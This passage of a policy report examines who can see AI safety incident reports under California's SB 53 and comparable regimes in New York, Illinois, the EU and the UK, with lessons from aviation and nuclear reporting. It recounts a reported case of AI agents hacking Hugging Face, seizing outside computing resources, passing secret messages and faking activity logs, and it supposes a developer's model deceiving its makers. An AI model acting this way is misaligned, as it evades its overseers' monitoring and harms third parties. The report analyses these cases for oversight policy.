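Legislators are guaranteed only the annual reports. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on the reports from covered employees. Both must anonymize and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Neither agency's report has to cover internal-use summaries, so the public may not even learn how many Cal OES received.

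The annual reports go to the Legislature and the Governor. SB 53 doesn't expressly require Cal OES or the Attorney General to publish them, but it doesn't exempt the reports from public-records requests.

Larkfield reported its model's deception to Cal OES by 18 March. Suppose one of its safety engineers also complained to the Attorney General.

| Record | Cal OES | A state legislator | A citizen |
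|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Sees all of it | Sees it only if Cal OES or the Attorney General passes it on | Cannot obtain it by request |
| Next summary of internal-use risks | Staff with a need to know see it | Has no route to it under SB 53 | Cannot obtain it by request |
| Safety engineer's complaint | Sees it only if the Attorney General passes it on | Sees it only if Cal OES or the Attorney General passes it on | Cannot obtain it by request |
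| Larkfield's 40-page investigation | Sees it only if Larkfield volunteers it | Sees it only if Larkfield volunteers it or a committee subpoenas it | Sees it only if Larkfield publishes it |
| Larkfield's published framework | Sees the redacted version | Sees the redacted version | Sees the redacted version |
| Annual incident report | Writes it | Receives anonymized totals | Can read or request the same totals |

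The citizen may therefore wait more than nine months to learn that such an incident happened, and even then won't learn that it happened at Larkfield. The same is true for a legislator who gets no briefing.

### When California receives no report

A developer can sometimes satisfy SB 53's incident-reporting section without sending California a report. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated federal rules then complies by meeting them, even if they don't require it to tell California anything. If a report went only to a federal agency, FOIA would govern access to it, and Cal OES would not have it to share with legislators or count in its annual report.

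The White House framework would be a poor candidate for designation. Cal OES would have to show that the framework's standards match or exceed California's, which is difficult when the framework is unpublished.

SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If Larkfield discovered a reportable deception while working for a federal agency, under a contract that forbids it to tell anyone else, it could argue that the contract overrides its duty to report to Cal OES. The word "strictly" should limit this argument to cases where Larkfield can't obey both the contract and the state law, but California officials may not be able to read the contract to check.

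### Why the Legislature limited access

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any statute that limits public access to official records. The Legislature's one-sentence finding in SB 53 is that publishing details from the three kinds of report could endanger the public or hamper officials responding to an incident.

This is a strong reason to withhold instructions for defeating a monitoring system, but a weaker one to withhold the date of an incident or the fact that it involved internal use. The need to protect an emergency response also ends when the response does, whereas the exemption continues indefinitely.

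The finding doesn't mention trade secrets, although developers usually raise them first and other parts of SB 53 protect them. It also doesn't claim that secrecy makes companies more candid. It leaves out the most obvious reason to protect employees' reports, that an employer might identify and punish the author.

### How the bill became more secretive

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made more information public than the version that passed in September. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (July 2025), describes the July version and the amendments the committee wanted.

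| Subject | July text, with committee amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of internal-use risk | Developer publishes them, with redactions | Developer sends summaries to Cal OES in confidence |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Outside evaluators | Developer publishes how much access they had, whether they were independent and what limits it placed on their disclosures | Developer publishes the extent of their involvement |
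| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Deception by a model | Reportable unless it happens in a test designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Who gets whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors working on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

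The change to internal-use assessments took the most information away from the public. Under the July text, each developer would have posted these assessments on its website on a schedule it set, and readers could have compared companies. The final law gives summaries of the assessments to Cal OES and no one else.

Dropping the audits from SB 53 had a limited effect on public access. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the official digests of each version, auditors would have sent the Attorney General only a high-level summary, and the bill exempted that summary from public-records requests. The audits would mainly have helped the state by giving it an independent opinion on whether a developer had followed its own safety rules.

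The digests also show that legislators added the public-records exemptions in stages. The first version to require incident reports, in early July, mentioned none. The next version exempted incident reports, employee reports and audit summaries. A later version removed the audits, and the September amendments moved incident reporting from the Attorney General to Cal OES and exempted internal-use assessments.

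Those last amendments went into print less than a week before the committee's hearing on 11 September. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the committee that the changes followed intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration" (CalMatters). In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell criticized the amendments that narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection.

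Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, acknowledged that SB 53's public disclosures would be "more high level" than the private ones European regulators receive. His office still presented the bill as more open than European law, because large developers would have to post their safety plans publicly.

SB 1047, Wiener's 2024 bill, would have gone further than either version of SB 53. According to the committee's September analysis, it would have required developers to hire third-party auditors, and both the public and the Attorney General would have received redacted copies of the required records. The Attorney General could also have requested the unredacted copies. SB 53 requires developers to keep their unredacted text but gives no official an express right to request it.

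Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost, not on the risks of how people used them. In the passages of his veto message that the committee quotes, he doesn't object to the bill's disclosure rules.

### The hack that California's law did not cover

SB 53's reporting rules were first publicly tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The models carried out 17,600 hacking actions over about four days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing on 10 August. The models took over outside computing resources and entered parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

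At that hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also quotes a Cal OES spokesperson, who said the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

Most of the definition supports Cal OES. The hack caused no known death or injury, and nothing made public suggests that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but under the final text, loss of control is reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

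The rule on deception makes the case less clear. An independent investigation by METR, a research nonprofit, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like using deception to defeat a developer's monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not their honesty. Wiener's 2025 press release also gave a lie that a developer catches "during routine testing" as an example of something reportable.

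Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depends on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which SB 53 doesn't define. Cal OES could reasonably have concluded that models trying to steal test answers did not come close to causing a catastrophe, but someone else could conclude that models able to hide a real cyberattack from their developer had shown the kind of risk the law describes.

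METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had testified. The hearing's background paper described the threshold as death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It did not mention deception, so legislators who relied on it would not have known to ask about the logs.

The bill's July 2025 text would have made a report much more likely. It covered any loss of control that damaged property, with no minimum value, and any deception outside a test designed to elicit it. But by the end of that month, the bill exempted incident reports from public-records requests, so even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, the public would have depended on the company's own account.

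OpenAI also controlled what METR and its partner Redwood Research could examine. According to Mission Local, which published Pho's article, OpenAI limited the researchers to an 18-day period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised their report but noted that it hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

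Legislators learned about the hack much as the public did. At the August hearing, which the Assembly streamed online, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic described recent incidents and took questions. Anthropic's Kyla Guru testified that after OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either, Mission Local reported.

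Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her committee had analysed the bill twice before it passed. If she couldn't tell whether developers were complying, an ordinary citizen had little chance of finding out.

### What OpenAI and Wiener wanted next

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout a model's development. It proposed defining those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin).

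That definition would fit the Hugging Face hack. It would fit less well if a model broke out of its test environment and damaged only its developer's systems, or if it disrupted another company without reaching confidential information.

The request concerned which incidents the law should cover, not public access to the reports. If the Legislature added these incidents to the reporting duty without changing the exemption, the new reports would be exempt too. Cal OES would learn more, but the public would see only a larger number in the annual report unless the developer chose to publish an account.

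Wiener argued that California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047. He told Mission Local that it would have covered the hack because it gave the state several ways to act. He wrote the vetoed bill and was running for Congress at the time, so he had an interest in saying so. Calvin claimed more cautiously that the state could by then have begun setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to take extra precautions. On 3 September Wiener joined other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow AI development, which went well beyond changing California's reporting rules.

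On 31 August, the California Legislature approved SB 813, a separate bill to create a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026).

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the process wouldn't fix the reporting threshold.

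*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., November 2026), concluded that California needed to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. The report describes SB 53 as a way of trusting companies to manage risks while letting government bodies verify their claims. In the Hugging Face case, Cal OES received no report to verify through the law's incident-reporting system.

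California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). The lawsuit could reveal more than an incident report would have, because the state can demand internal documents through discovery, and evidence filed in court is normally public unless a judge seals it.

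### What Cal OES has published

Cal OES runs a confidential online portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports. Its SB 53 page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains what they can submit but doesn't include the number of reports received. Snow's testimony and the spokesperson's statement are the clearest public explanations of how Cal OES interprets the threshold. There appear to be no court cases or press reports about a public-records request being refused under the three exemptions.

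The agency has published little so far, but its first annual incident report isn't due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports. The register has space for a link to each report, which suggests that the public will be able to read the incident report.

That report will cover incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The agency must review all incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The agency decided that the Hugging Face hack fell below the threshold, so its first annual total could be zero.

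## How do New York, Illinois, the European Union and the United Kingdom handle the same information?

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. The European Union (EU) supervises frontier developers under its AI Act, and the United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing. This section compares what a developer must or may hand over under each system, what the government can withhold, whether a public-interest test can override the secrecy, and what the regulator must publish.

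### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four types of critical safety incident as SB 53. Developers will report to an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.

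A frontier developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, whereas California allows 15 days. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. California lets developers set that schedule themselves.

The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from New York's public-records law, the Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), and has no public-interest test. If the office passes a report to another state agency, that agency's copy is exempt too. As with SB 53, a federal agency's copy would need its own exemption under FOIA.

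The exemption for internal-use reports appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to reports made under section 1421, which covers documents that developers publish, but developers send their internal-use summaries under section 1422. A requester could therefore argue that the summaries are not exempt. A court would probably reject this, because the exemption names internal-use assessments and the Act requires the office to set up a confidential way to submit them.

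FOIL's ordinary rules apply to anything the Act doesn't exempt. They protect trade secrets, but other commercial information only if its release would substantially injure the company's competitive position. Large developers must file statements that identify the company, its offices in the state and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns at least 5% of it. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The Act doesn't exempt the statements, so a reporter could ask for the ownership details.

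New York's office has more freedom than Cal OES to share what it receives. It can send internal-use summaries as well as incident reports to "other governmental entities". It may consider the risk to trade secrets before doing so, but doesn't have to. The Act doesn't specify whether those entities include the Legislature. From 2028 the office must send an annual report with anonymized incident totals to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of two committees. The Act neither requires the office to publish this report nor exempts it from FOIL.

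California and New York can both let developers follow equivalent federal reporting rules instead of state ones. Unlike California's SB 53, New York's law requires those developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. New York's office can also write regulations without a new statute, and it may consider requiring companies to publish more, including information about an incident after it has happened.

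Two bills introduced in 2026 would change the rules again. One would make companies periodically re-apply for the FOIL exceptions that cover their records, according to BillTrack50's *NY S09777* (2026). That bill might not affect reports under the RAISE Act, since the Act exempts them without requiring companies to apply. The other, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would introduce outside verification of developers' compliance and amend the public officers law, which contains FOIL.

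### Illinois

Illinois is the only state that requires AI developers to publish audits of their compliance with safety rules. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, including whether it followed its own framework. The developer must post the auditor's report on its website within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions and a summary, and send the redacted version to the state. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to mandate such audits.

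The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must also explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial stake in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

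The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may ban note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer also chooses what to black out in the published report, and can do so on the same grounds as in California, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. Those grounds could justify hiding how a safeguard works, but would be much harder to apply to a finding that the company had ignored its own safety rules.

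Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, both to the state's emergency management agency and to the Attorney General. Large developers also send the agency summaries of their internal-use assessments. The law exempts five kinds of record from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act, with no public-interest test:

- incident reports
- internal-use reports
- unredacted audit reports
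- auditors' notes and working papers
- reports from covered employees

The exemption for unredacted audit reports is odd, because the law entitles officials to see only the redacted version, which the public can also read. The exemption would matter only if a developer volunteered the full report or the Attorney General obtained it in an investigation.

More seriously, the exemption for employees' reports cites the wrong section. It covers reports "made under Section 30", but Section 30 only preserves duties under other laws, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A requester could therefore argue that employees' reports are public records. A judge might correct the mistake, and exemptions for personal privacy might protect the employee's name, but an engineer deciding whether to complain about an employer can't be sure of either.

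Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the General Assembly after strongly considering the same risks as in California. They must send legislators and the governor anonymized totals each year from 2029. Illinois can accept federal rules as a substitute for its own only if they require equivalent independent audits. The law doesn't specify whether a federal audit that stayed confidential would be equivalent, and this could determine whether the public keeps its access to audit reports.

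### The European Union

The EU receives more detailed information from developers than the states do. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Many developers show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must publish summaries of these documents only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

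The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Before then, it depended on cooperation. In March, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training-data summary that the Act requires, according to Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026). In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to give access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

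The European Commission can now order a developer to open its model for evaluation. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for source code, model weights, and any access that the developer's own staff have. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what evaluators do, so the company can't learn the test questions.

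Article 78 of the AI Act is the main confidentiality guarantee. Everyone who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as well as public security and the integrity of investigations. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion makes theft less likely, but it could leave nothing to release if someone later requests the records. The same duties apply to outside experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model.

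**Regulation 1049/2001** gives people living in the EU a right to request the Commission's documents, including those it received from companies. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take 15 more. It must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if release would harm public security, with no public-interest override. As under FOIA, it must still release the parts of a document that no exception covers.

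This test could help someone who wants to read a report on a dangerous model, because the danger is a reason for disclosure. But the Commission can avoid examining a document if the EU courts let it presume that releasing any document of that type would cause harm. A dispute about the social media platform X is the best guide to how the Commission might treat AI safety reports.

In September 2023, X sent the European Commission its first assessment of the risks its service posed, as the Digital Services Act requires. A journalist asked for the assessment two weeks later. The Commission refused, first to protect X's commercial interests and later also to protect its own investigation of the company. It relied on a general presumption against disclosure instead of examining the assessment passage by passage.

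The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission said releasing the report would damage its dialogue with platforms and expose it to lawsuits if it misjudged which passages were sensitive. It also argued that scrutinising a platform's compliance was a private interest, so it had no public interest to weigh.

In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), Teresa Anjinho rejected these arguments and found maladministration. Platforms must cooperate by law and can be fined if they don't, so she thought partial disclosure was unlikely to destroy the trust the dialogue depends on. She also found a growing public interest in timely information about the risks of large platforms. She issued the decision on 7 May 2026, more than two and a half years after the request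 and after the Commission had refused to follow her recommendation. The Ombudsman can't force an institution to release a document.

A person who requested a developer's model report would have a weaker case than the journalist did. The Ombudsman relied heavily on platforms' duty to eventually publish their risk assessments, with redactions, which means they can't expect the whole document to stay secret. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for the reports developers send under the Code of Practice. The Ombudsman also noted that the Digital Services Act has no special access rules for risk assessments. The 2026 regulation, however, sets detailed rules on who may see the file once the Commission begins proceedings that could lead to a fine, and the Commission could argue that a public request would bypass them.

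The accused developer can see the file, mainly through its outside lawyers and experts, but the public cannot. The regulation makes it harder for companies to mark everything as secret. The Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, describe what it blacked out and supply a version that can be disclosed. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. It can also disclose genuine business secrets if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object.

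There appear to be no published requests for a developer's AI Act reports, or refusals of such requests, since August 2026. Earlier requests on AskTheEU, a website where people make their correspondence with EU institutions public, concerned other material. In response to one, the Commission released a slide deck on how the AI Act fits with other laws (*AI Act presentation* (2025)). The Commission refused another request, for its correspondence with Apple about "Siri AI", but that request (*DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*) arose under the EU's competition rules for digital markets.

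The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models that pose systemic risks, but not developers' reports or annual incident totals.

### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), can't compel a company to provide a model, so it depends on agreements with developers. The government has published at least one, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). It promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, but it is not legally binding and lasts 36 months. It has no clause on trade secrets or freedom of information, though it allows separate binding agreements, which probably contain any nondisclosure terms for unreleased models.

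The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a second memorandum, which covers joint research and builds on the two sides' existing work on model testing. Google DeepMind expects to share proprietary models and data and to publish joint reports (Google DeepMind, 2025). The public therefore knows more about the purpose of the UK's agreements than about that of CAISI's, but little about what AISI can publish if a developer objects.

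The government also withholds information about which models AISI has tested. In a January 2026 parliamentary question, it was asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that AISI aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

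The name of a tested model reveals almost nothing about how it works, but a full list would show which companies had refused access and whether the voluntary system was working. Officials have given totals before. AISI tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*.

Press reports later showed that the arrangement was fragile. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Later that month, the White House wanted new OpenAI and Anthropic models to go through a US review before AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October, the White House had reversed its decision to block the British tests (Butcher,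 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). No UK law required the government to tell the public about any of these events.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its work. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how its researchers look for vulnerabilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. The two companies published their own accounts at the same time. But AISI has no legal duty to publish a test result, and a developer that dislikes its reports can stop providing models.

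The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers AISI because it is part of a government department. Two exemptions are especially relevant:

- **Section 41** covers information that someone outside the department supplied, if they could successfully sue over its release as a breach of confidence. The Act applies no public-interest test here, but the public interest can be a defence in such a lawsuit, so officials have to consider it anyway.
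- **Section 43** covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests. Officials can withhold it only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

Under section 43 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act, the department must release the information if the public interests in disclosing and withholding it are equal. Under the EU's test, the information would be withheld in that case, because the public interest in disclosure has to override the harm.

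Section 41 would fit a safety assessment that a developer gave AISI in confidence, but it would fit the access agreement itself less well. In a 2006 case about an airport deal between Derry City Council and Ryanair, a tribunal held that the contract was not information one side had obtained from the other, because both had agreed to it. DSIT would therefore probably need section 43 to withhold its agreements with developers, which would require it to weigh the public interest. National security exemptions could also apply, especially if intelligence agencies took part in the tests.

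A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order the department to release the document. The department can appeal to a tribunal, but unlike the European Commission in the X case, it can't disregard the decision.

Nobody appears to have published a freedom of information request for AISI's testing agreements. The closest example is a request by Valliance, a consultancy, about the government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI. *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (UKTN, 2026) reports the department's reply that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum in the seven months since signing. The reply concerned the government's own activity, not OpenAI's secrets, and showed that a widely publicized agreement had produced fewer results than people might have assumed. It doesn't tell us whether AISI tested OpenAI's models under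 other arrangements.

### What a reporter could find out

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, discovers its internal model's deception on 3 March 2029, after both state laws have taken effect. New York and Illinois receive a report by 6 March and refuse to give it to a reporter. In Illinois, however, Larkfield's next audit might find that the company ignored its own incident-response rules, and the reporter could then read about that failure on Larkfield's website.

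The AI Office may not receive an incident report, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and nobody was hurt. It might learn about the deception from Larkfield's report on the model's risks. The reporter could request that document and argue that the public interest overrides Larkfield's commercial interests, but the Commission might refuse without examining the document. In the UK, AISI would know about the deception only if Larkfield told it or its own tests revealed it.

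| | New York | Illinois | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers hand over | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and redacted audits | Incident reports; risk reports under the Code; access to models on demand | Whatever they volunteer |
| What the government can withhold | Incident and internal-use reports | Those reports, unredacted audits, auditors' papers and employees' reports | Documents whose release would harm commercial interests, investigations or security | Confidences, commercial information and security information |
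| Public-interest test | None for these records | None for these records | Yes for commercial interests and investigations, but not security | Yes for commercial interests; indirectly for confidences |
| What the regulator must publish | List of large developers | List of large developers | List of models with systemic risk | Nothing about its tests |
| Regular report to legislators | Anonymized totals from 2028 | Anonymized totals from 2029 | No incident totals required | None required |

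Illinois's published audits help outsiders most, because they name the company and contain an independent opinion of its conduct. Readers can look for problems without already knowing they exist or waiting for an agency to answer a request.

The public-interest tests in Europe are less useful than they look. The journalist who wanted X's report waited more than two and a half years and still didn't get the full text from the Commission. An AI developer could replace its model several times in that period. The UK's test is more promising because the Information Commissioner can enforce it, but it can't lead to the disclosure of anything about a model that AISI never received.

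Shorter reporting deadlines and deeper access to models help officials but don't make any more information public. The EU could inspect every part of Larkfield's model and still publish less about the company than Illinois would. But a European reader can check what powers the evaluators have and how they must handle a company's secrets, whereas the White House has not published the rules for its reviews.

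## Did promises of confidentiality bring better reporting and safety in other industries?

Confidential reporting has its best record in aviation, where pilots and other staff now send NASA more than 10,000 reports in a typical month. Similar promises in cybersecurity and health care brought in much less. None of these programmes can isolate the effect of confidentiality, because governments usually offered it together with something else, such as immunity from fines. Their records can still show whether people reported more once they had protection, and whether outsiders could check what resulted from the reports.

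### Aviation's near misses

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too soon and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning the rest of the industry, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

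The FAA wanted to hear about such mistakes, but it could also punish the pilots who made them. It opened its own reporting programme in May 1975. The pilots' union insisted that someone other than the FAA receive the reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. In April 1976 NASA, which doesn't license or punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding.

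NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, then destroy the original report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reproduces the FAA's promise to limit punishment. The FAA may still find that someone broke a rule, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence if the violation was accidental, they reported it within 10 days, and the FAA has found no other violation by them in the previous five years. The promise doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot is unqualified.

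The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. Protection probably contributed to this growth, but we can't tell from the figures how much. The FAA offered immunity from the beginning, so there is no earlier period without it for comparison, and online filing has since made reporting easier. The number of reports also follows the number of flights. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Better evidence for the promise is that people have relied on it for 50 years, and NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity in that time.

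Anyone can search a public database of reports that NASA's analysts have selected and anonymized. InvestigateWest, a nonprofit newsroom, used the reports for a story on frequent safety problems at airports and in the air. Readers can learn about a hazard this way, but they usually can't tell which airline was involved or whether anyone fixed the problem. Confidentiality also limits what NASA can do with a report. A 1997 paper, *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, listed the limits that come with immunity and confidentiality among the main obstacles to improving NASA's safety alerts.

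NASA has sent more than 8,150 of these alerts to organisations that can act on them. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for an open one. The reports also influenced the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. However, NASA accepts that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

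### What airlines share with the FAA

Airlines run a parallel scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report their own mistakes to the airline and the FAA. Under 49 U.S.C. 40123, the FAA must not disclose safety information that people provide voluntarily if it finds that disclosure would discourage them from providing it and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties.

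By January 2011, 62 of 94 US airlines had joined ASAP, according to the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011). The benefit they mentioned most often was safety data they couldn't have obtained otherwise. When the FAA asked airlines outside the programme why they hadn't joined, 13 of their 44 answers concerned small size or limited resources, and only one concerned confidentiality and data protection. The law already protected the reports, so confidentiality may still have mattered to the airlines that joined. But stronger confidentiality would probably have attracted few of the others.

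American and Delta had withdrawn from the Aviation Safety Action Program because of concerns that pilots could be punished for what they voluntarily reported, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*.

Protection from punishment can also go too far. In January 2006, a mechanic died in El Paso while looking for an oil leak on an engine that two pilots were running. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked for the accident to be covered by the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). An FAA inspector complained that the accident had been accepted, which prompted an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2009). The auditors found that poor guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse" and described ASAP as "a missed opportunity" (quoted in AIN's *FAA industry safety program needs work, DOT says*, 2009). The FAA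 had no central database to look for trends across airlines.

Auditors found a similar problem in a programme for air traffic controllers. The FAA collected reports of their mistakes but didn't use them effectively to improve safety, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012). By the end of 2013, a combined FAA system held voluntary data covering 95% of airline operations. But the agency didn't let its inspectors use the confidential data when overseeing an airline, because airlines had never shared it for that purpose. The restriction made airlines more willing to share data but kept warnings from the officials best placed to act on them.

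### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, grew quickly. According to *INPO status and evaluation program*, by December 1981 it had evaluated 50 operating stations, and its members included every utility with a nuclear plant running or under construction. INPO's plant evaluations stay private, and the *Critical Mass* ruling protected the safety reports INPO shared with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

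Every utility belongs to the institute, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members to measure how much secrecy increased reporting. Utilities also had a separate reason to cooperate, since another accident like Three Mile Island could have ruined the whole industry.

The institute cared about how officials used information as well as who could read it. In 1989 its president complained to the NRC about "inappropriate regulatory use" of plant performance data, according to the NRC's *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (1989). A secrecy rule wouldn't have addressed this complaint, because the NRC already had the data.

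American nuclear plants have become safer and more reliable, but it is hard to credit any one organisation. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, from the industry's trade group NEI, attributes two decades of improvement to the utilities' safety culture, the NRC, the institute and a greater focus on risk in the NRC's rules. The blogger Devanney thinks the institute deserves far more credit than the NRC, which he argues "could disappear tomorrow" without plant operations getting worse. He also concedes that much of the rise in plants' output in the 1980s came from growing demand for electricity. His claim about the NRC is untested, because the institute has always worked alongside a regulator that can shut plants down.

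Two members of Congress worried that the NRC might depend too much on evaluations the public couldn't see. At their request, GAO, Congress's auditor, examined in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) whether the NRC used the institute's reports in place of its own oversight. According to GAO, both members accepted that the reports could supplement the NRC's work if it used them properly. People living near a plant can read the NRC's inspection reports but not the institute's, so they lose information whenever the NRC relies on the institute's evaluations instead of doing its own.

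### Cybersecurity firms that stayed away

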